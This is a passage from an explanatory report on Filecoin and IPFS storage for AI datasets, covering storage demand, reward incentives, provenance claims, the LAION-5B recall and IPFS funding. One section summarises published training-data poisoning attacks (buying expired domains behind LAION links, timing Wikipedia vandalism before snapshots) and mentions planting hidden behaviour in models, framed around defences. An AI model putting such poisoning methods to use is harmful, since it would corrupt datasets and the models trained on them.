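A fault rate of 2.7% means Mongo2Stor missed about one proof in 37. It probably hadn't lost the data, since 99.8% of downloads succeeded, and an outage or a late transaction also counts as a fault. Dealbot tests its own files rather than customers' files, which is another reason for the lab to try downloading the files it stored.

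### How much people store and pay for

Filecoin Onchain Cloud started small, with 49.41 TiB in 478 data sets and 81 wallets set up to pay, according to Filecoin's launch announcement. The lab's two copies alone would have come to 40 TiB. The forecasting tool gives a much lower figure for April 2026, about 2.25 TiB in 475 active data sets, and it isn't clear why this differs so much from the figure in the announcement.

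Payments have grown quickly since then but are still small. Chan reported that the annual rate of payments through Filecoin Pay, the service's payment system, rose from $663 in January to $59,327 at the end of August, while the number of active payers rose from 73 to 119. If all that money went to storage at $2.50 per TiB per month, it would pay for just under 2,000 TiB, counting every copy, compared with 49 TiB earlier.

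The archival network is nominally far bigger. As of November 2025, its capacity had been falling while the share in use rose, according to Coindoo's *Filecoin News* (2025). A network upgrade had led to a surge in penalties, which pushed out operators who broke the rules. Filecoin's reward system makes it hard to judge whether the rising share in use reflects growing demand.

### Why stored data is a poor measure of demand

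Archival providers earn newly created currency, called block rewards, in proportion to the storage they commit. This alone would pay providers to add empty storage, so a program called Filecoin Plus is meant to favor useful data. A client applies to a reviewer, called an allocator, for DataCap, an allowance for storing approved data. A sector holding approved data counts ten times as much toward block rewards as an empty one.

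A provider with 100 TiB of approved data earns the same block rewards as one with 1,000 TiB of empty space. This gives providers good reason to store approved data for free, or to pose as clients and seek approval for worthless files. Both practices raise the network's total of stored data, so that total is a poor guide to whether anyone would pay to keep the data.

An undated engineering note, *What is Direct Data Onboarding (aka Direct FIL+)?*, mentioned in passing that most deals had no payment on the blockchain. The storage wasn't necessarily free, since some of those clients may have paid by ordinary invoice. Filecoin's *Charging for data* advised providers that they can't rely on block rewards as their only income.

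The tenfold reward also stopped distinguishing between providers. In the discussion of *Daybreak*, a reform proposal by Reiers, one participant put the share of sectors with DataCap at about 83%. If all sectors are the same size, those sectors collect 98% of the block rewards, because 0.83 × 10 is 8.3 and the remaining 17% count for only 0.17. At that share, providers need approval to earn much, so the tenfold reward works less as a bonus for useful data.

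The Filecoin Foundation tried to tighten the program. Its *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) described daily scores for allocators, based on how their clients and providers worked together. The update said that, starting in January, auditors would use them when deciding whether to give an allocator more DataCap.

The network has since moved toward dropping the program. Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026) set out a proposal, FIP-0118, which argues that approval has become "a weak signal of useful data". All new sectors would get the full reward without review. At first, 5% of each block reward would go to "service orchestrators", businesses that bring in paying customers. Over about nine quarters, the providers' share would fall from 95% to as low as 50%. The orchestrators' share could rise only in quarters when payments through Filecoin Pay reached a set target, and the network would destroy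 whatever they had not earned.

This would replace a reviewer's opinion of the data with evidence that someone paid to store it. Payments are harder to fake than applications, but an orchestrator could still pay itself through wallets it controls and collect a larger share of the rewards. The proposal limits this risk by starting with one registered orchestrator and requiring approval for others. Stored volume would become an even worse measure of demand, because empty sectors would earn as much as full ones.

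Block rewards are still much larger than payments through Filecoin Pay. Chan put block rewards at about 21.7 million units of Filecoin's currency a year. Even if one unit were worth only 10 cents, that would be $2.2 million, or 37 times a year of Filecoin Pay payments at August's rate. The network accepted FIP-0118 in September 2026 but had not scheduled it as of Chan's update that month.

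## Checking the claims about provenance, openness and concentration

A storage proof shows that a provider still holds certain bytes. The Filecoin Foundation's *How Decentralized AI and Data Storage are Building Trust in AI* (2024) makes a much larger claim, that an open record of AI data, with assurance that nobody has tampered with it, "combats bias" and promotes trust. A CID does give good assurance against tampering, but a biased dataset also has a valid CID, so the CID doesn't show whether the data is biased.

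### What a hash leaves open

Suppose the lab from the storage example publishes its 20 TiB of training text with a CID. Anyone who downloads the text and computes the same CID knows they have the bytes the lab packaged. They don't learn who wrote the text, whether the lab had permission to use it, or whether it is true.

Errors in dataset licenses and labels are common, and hashing the data leaves them in place. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) and found that popular hosting sites omitted the license more than 70% of the time and often listed the wrong one when they did include it. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs.

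A blockchain marketplace's ledger records which account listed a dataset, but that account may have no right to the data. For example, if someone used Algovera's scripts to copy a dataset from Hugging Face, the ledger would show that person as the publisher.

Hashes are more useful against someone who changes data after its publication. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes one such attack. Large image datasets are often lists of web links with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the linked domain names have since expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier experiments had planted hidden behavior in models by poisoning no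 larger a share of the training data.

If the creators had published a hash of each image, the downloading software could have rejected the replacements. Carlini and colleagues recommended this defense, but websites often resize or recompress their pictures, and a hash check rejects those harmlessly altered images along with the malicious ones. A full copy on IPFS or Filecoin avoids the problem because users don't have to go back to the original websites.

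Checking hashes doesn't stop their other attack. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, which many developers use to train models. Someone who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalize it just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of articles this way if nobody took other precautions. Everyone who downloaded that snapshot would get the same poisoned file, and its hash would match.

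A hash protects data only if the software checks it. In *War on CARs*, the developer fig (2026) surveyed software for the AT Protocol, the system behind Bluesky. The protocol uses CAR files, an archive format also used by IPFS and Filecoin, in which each block of data comes with its CID. Many of the projects didn't check that the blocks matched their CIDs. The survey wasn't comprehensive, and fig promotes a rival format, but anyone can confirm a missing check by reading the code. Users don't see that the check is missing, because unaltered files open normally without it.

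### Signatures, dates and training records

The lab can sign a dataset to show who published it. It hashes each file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with its private key. Users check the signature with the lab's public key, then hash the files themselves and compare the results with the manifest. If a file or the manifest has been altered since the lab signed it, one of these checks will fail.

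Verifying who published a file doesn't require a blockchain. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email address and records the event in a public log. The files can stay on Hugging Face, Amazon or Filecoin. A signature doesn't show that the data is good, because a careless or dishonest publisher can sign bad data.

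A blockchain adds a date that is hard to forge. If the lab records a CID in March, it can't present a different dataset in July as the March version. Other public records can do this too. In 1995, the company Surety began printing hashes in *The New York Times* so that customers could show a document existed by a given date. A blockchain is faster, and its record doesn't depend on one company.

None of this shows that the lab trained a particular model on that dataset, since it could record a clean dataset and train on another one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to test for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and saved copies of the model from different stages. The verifier reruns some stretches of training and checks that the results are close to the saved copies. They seldom match exactly,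 because of the same rounding differences that defeated Bacalhau's hash comparison. The verifier can also test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the examples it was supposedly just trained on.

Hashes are useful here because they commit the developer to a dataset before the inspection. But the verifier also needs the data, the saved models and a lot of computing power. The Filecoin Foundation suggests that regulators may soon require companies to demonstrate the history of their training data, and that Filecoin can help companies comply. A regulator would have to rely on the company's own records or on an inspection like this one for most of that history.

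### The announced AI uses

The Foundation's 2024 article lists five AI projects as users of Filecoin and gives each a sentence or two. It provides no CIDs, data volumes or outside checks for any of them. The omission is surprising because anyone could use a published CID to look up the storage record, download a sample and compare the hashes.

ClimateGPT is the best documented of these examples. The Foundation credits this family of language models about climate change to EQTY Lab, a company that makes provenance tools, and says it is "built on Filecoin". Thulke and colleagues described the models' training and test results in *ClimateGPT* (2024), and anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face. "Built on Filecoin" can refer to storing files or records but not to training, because the storage network doesn't train models. Three of the models are versions of Meta's Llama 2 trained further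 on 4.2 billion tokens about climate. Meta has not published Llama 2's training data, so no provenance record for those three models can cover all their training data.

The Foundation's claims about Nuklai grew faster than the evidence for them. It first said that the company had put its metadata on Filecoin, and by August 2024 it was describing a collaboration "to archive the world's data". Qureshi (2024), in *Nuklai and Filecoin Team Up To Decentralize Data For Training AI Models*, reported that the actual plan was to store datasets through Lighthouse, a service built on Filecoin. Users would reach the data through Nuklai's own website, so access would still depend partly on one company. Qureshi also noted that most blockchain AI projects were failing to deliver concrete products, and that the price of Nuklai's token had fallen 88% in under three months. The fall makes it less certain that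 Nuklai will survive to pay for the storage, though it doesn't show that the storage failed.

SingularityNET's agreement likewise concerned metadata, which helps people find a dataset but doesn't contain the data itself. The Foundation says Theoriq's agents are "trained using open data hosted on the Filecoin network", but it earlier described an agent that looked up answers in Filecoin's documentation. An agent can look up documents without being trained on them, because lookup doesn't change the model's weights.

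Bagel planned to have developers train models on Filecoin storage providers' hardware. In 2025 it released Paris, an image generator whose eight parts it trained separately, with no communication between them, and it put the weights on Hugging Face. The release doesn't show that Filecoin's providers did any of the training.

The Filecoin Foundation's list had changed by the following spring. *Why Verifiable AI Starts with Filecoin* names Recall, Theoriq, Ungate AI and AIWS as projects already using the network's storage, again without CIDs or amounts. Some of them may well store a lot of data there, but the announcements are weak evidence of that, and weaker evidence that the storage made anyone's AI more trustworthy.

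### Wide copying and recall

Decentralized storage can keep a published dataset available after its publisher loses interest or a host comes under pressure, but it can't make a developer publish one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe", the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, though the weights were mostly downloadable. The developers could have put the missing information on Hugging Face for free, so a lack of storage didn't hold them back.

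Wide copying also makes mistakes hard to undo. LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, was a list of 5.85 billion image links and captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

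LAION could stop distributing the dataset, but it could not delete the copies other people already had. It suggested that they compare the old list with the new one and delete anything missing from the new one, which depended on their cooperation. The dataset's reliance on links helped somewhat, because once a website took down an illegal image, nobody could newly download it from there. Carlini's attackers exploited the same weakness to replace images, since the content behind a link can change after the list is published.

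If LAION had put the images themselves on IPFS and Filecoin, a recall would have involved several groups of people:

- LAION would unpin the files and delete them from its own machines. It could look up which other machines advertised the same CIDs and ask their owners to do likewise, but would miss anyone who was offline or kept a private copy.
- Gateway operators would block the CIDs. Many use a shared denylist called Badbits, which contains hashes of the CIDs so that the list itself doesn't direct people to illegal material.
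- Providers on Filecoin Onchain Cloud would delete the affected pieces.
- Archival providers would delete any readable copy and refuse to serve the data. They can't cut one file out of a sealed sector, so erasing it completely means giving up the whole sector, with anything else in it, and paying a termination fee.

Someone could evade a block by adding the same image again with different settings, which would give it a new CID. Encryption doesn't help with a public dataset, because the publisher has already given out the key.

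Content addressing does make some of this easier. A CID identifies the offending file exactly, so people can report it without passing the image around. After LAION published a cleaned dataset, users could keep every unchanged block and download only the new ones.

Supporters of open data can also fairly reply that Thiel was able to examine LAION-5B and find the problem because LAION had published it. Outsiders can't examine a private dataset, which may contain the same material. Blythman and colleagues had made this argument in general terms. But an auditor needs only access, which LAION could provide from an ordinary server it controlled. Permanent copies matter more when someone removes data that should have stayed up, such as public records that a new government dislikes. The network treats harmful data and public records the same way, so a publisher who isn't sure what is in a dataset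 should audit it before spreading copies.

### Where AI is concentrated

The Filecoin Foundation calls decentralized storage "a way to prevent AI power from becoming too concentrated". How much it could do depends on which parts of AI a few companies control:

| Layer | Who has the most control | Alternatives | What Filecoin or Bacalhau adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, many of them for Nvidia | Few at comparable performance | Nothing |
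| Training | A few companies with very large groups of processors | Smaller public projects, and runs spread over many sites | Bacalhau can prepare data |
| Data | Companies with private user data or expensive licenses | Common Crawl's web archive and other public datasets | Filecoin can hold published data |
| Storage | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Smaller cloud companies, universities, free hubs | Filecoin is a direct alternative |
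| Use | Companies that run closed models as online services | Open weights on a user's own or rented machines | Bacalhau can run a model near data |

The layers overlap. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that gives its archive away, for example, but it keeps the archive on Amazon's servers.

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a report by Vance-Law and Bligen based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chipmaking and the training of the most advanced models remain concentrated, and that working alternatives exist everywhere else. Those alternatives may still have few users. The center also favors decentralization, and the builders of three of the projects wrote their own case studies. But even these sympathetic researchers found that the concentration is in chipmaking and advanced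 model training, which Filecoin and Bacalhau barely touch.

Those layers are also becoming more demanding. According to the OECD, the computing power behind AI has doubled about every six months since 2010, whereas computing power in the decades before doubled about every two years.

By a rough calculation, storage prices matter little to someone training a large model. Kimi K2's training text is about 60 terabytes. Storing two copies on Filecoin Onchain Cloud would cost about $3,300 a year, and standard storage on Amazon would cost about $15,400 at the older list price. The training run estimated earlier, with 2,000 processors for six weeks, would cost about $4 million if each processor rented for $2 an hour. Using Filecoin instead of Amazon for a year would save about 0.3% of that. A lab with petabytes of video would save more on storage but would still have to pay for the processors.

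Cheaper storage has more effect on the cloud market itself. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes that market as an oligopoly in which high switching costs lock in customers. CIDs make switching slightly easier, because a customer can move a dataset without changing its name. Equitable Growth proposes publicly owned cloud services and common technical standards that make switching easier. Either could also cover processors, which Filecoin's storage market doesn't.

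Open weights have probably done more than storage networks to spread the use of AI. Mozilla reported that, as of September 1, 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open, and it put the open models about four months behind. Users can run the open models without their developers' permission, wherever the files are stored.

### Who keeps IPFS running

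IPFS has tended to concentrate. In *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023), Balduf and colleagues found a high share of its machines in commercial cloud data centers. Most people reach IPFS content through gateways, and there are now fewer large ones. When Cloudflare closed its public gateway in August 2024, it directed users to ipfs.io and dweb.link, both of which Shipyard ran on behalf of Protocol Labs. The browser maker Brave dropped its built-in IPFS support the same year, and Infura closed its IPFS service in August 2026.

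Nine days after Infura's closure, Shipyard announced that it was losing its funding too. In *IPFS & libp2p Devs Go Independent* (2024), Schmahmann had presented the team as independent, but it still relied on Protocol Labs for money. Shipyard had already handed two versions of the libp2p networking software to community maintainers, citing trouble with resources (Shipyard, 2025).

Wood and Schmahmann wrote that Kubo, Helia and Boxo would no longer have dedicated maintainers. Kubo is the main program for running an IPFS machine, Helia is a version for browsers and other JavaScript software, and Boxo is a library that Kubo depends on. Shipyard also ran the servers that new IPFS machines contact first to find the rest of the network. By its own figures, it had recently rebuilt the gateways to carry about three times the traffic at 80% lower cost, so the decision did not result from a failure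 to control gateway spending.

Critics said that a network meant to have no single point of failure depended on one company's budget. Molly Mackinlay, who used to lead the IPFS project at Protocol Labs, said that IPFS was not shutting down and could withstand one group's departure. The IPFS Foundation would give grants to individual maintainers instead of paying for a central team, and development would focus on tools that let browsers fetch content directly. She was right that the protocol doesn't need Shipyard. The code is open source, old CIDs still identify the same files, and machines running the software can keep exchanging data.

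A developer who ran Kubo and Helia in production was not reassured, and asked who would receive confidential reports of security flaws after September, who could release a fix, and who would keep the denylist up to date. These questions are pressing for anyone hosting datasets because an unpatched flaw could let an attacker take over the machines that hold them. Grants for particular tasks don't automatically make anyone responsible for handling emergencies.

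The move to browsers had begun before the funding ended. In May 2026, Shipyard started redirecting people who opened ipfs.io and dweb.link addresses to inbrowser.link (Shipyard, 2026). That site loads a small program into the visitor's browser. The program fetches the blocks and checks their hashes there, so a gateway can no longer substitute a different file unnoticed, but visitors have to trust the site that supplies the program. By default, the program queried a server at delegated-ipfs.dev to find which machines had a file, and that server was among those Shipyard stopped operating.

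Shipyard's IPFS work ended on September 30. A grant listed by Karma, a site that tracks such awards, shows the new funding model. Filecoin's public-goods program is paying for three months of work, including bug fixes, security patches and new releases, on the JavaScript version of libp2p, which Helia uses to communicate. The grant doesn't cover Kubo. Some of the work is urgent because Chrome is removing a feature that browsers need for one method of connecting directly to other machines.
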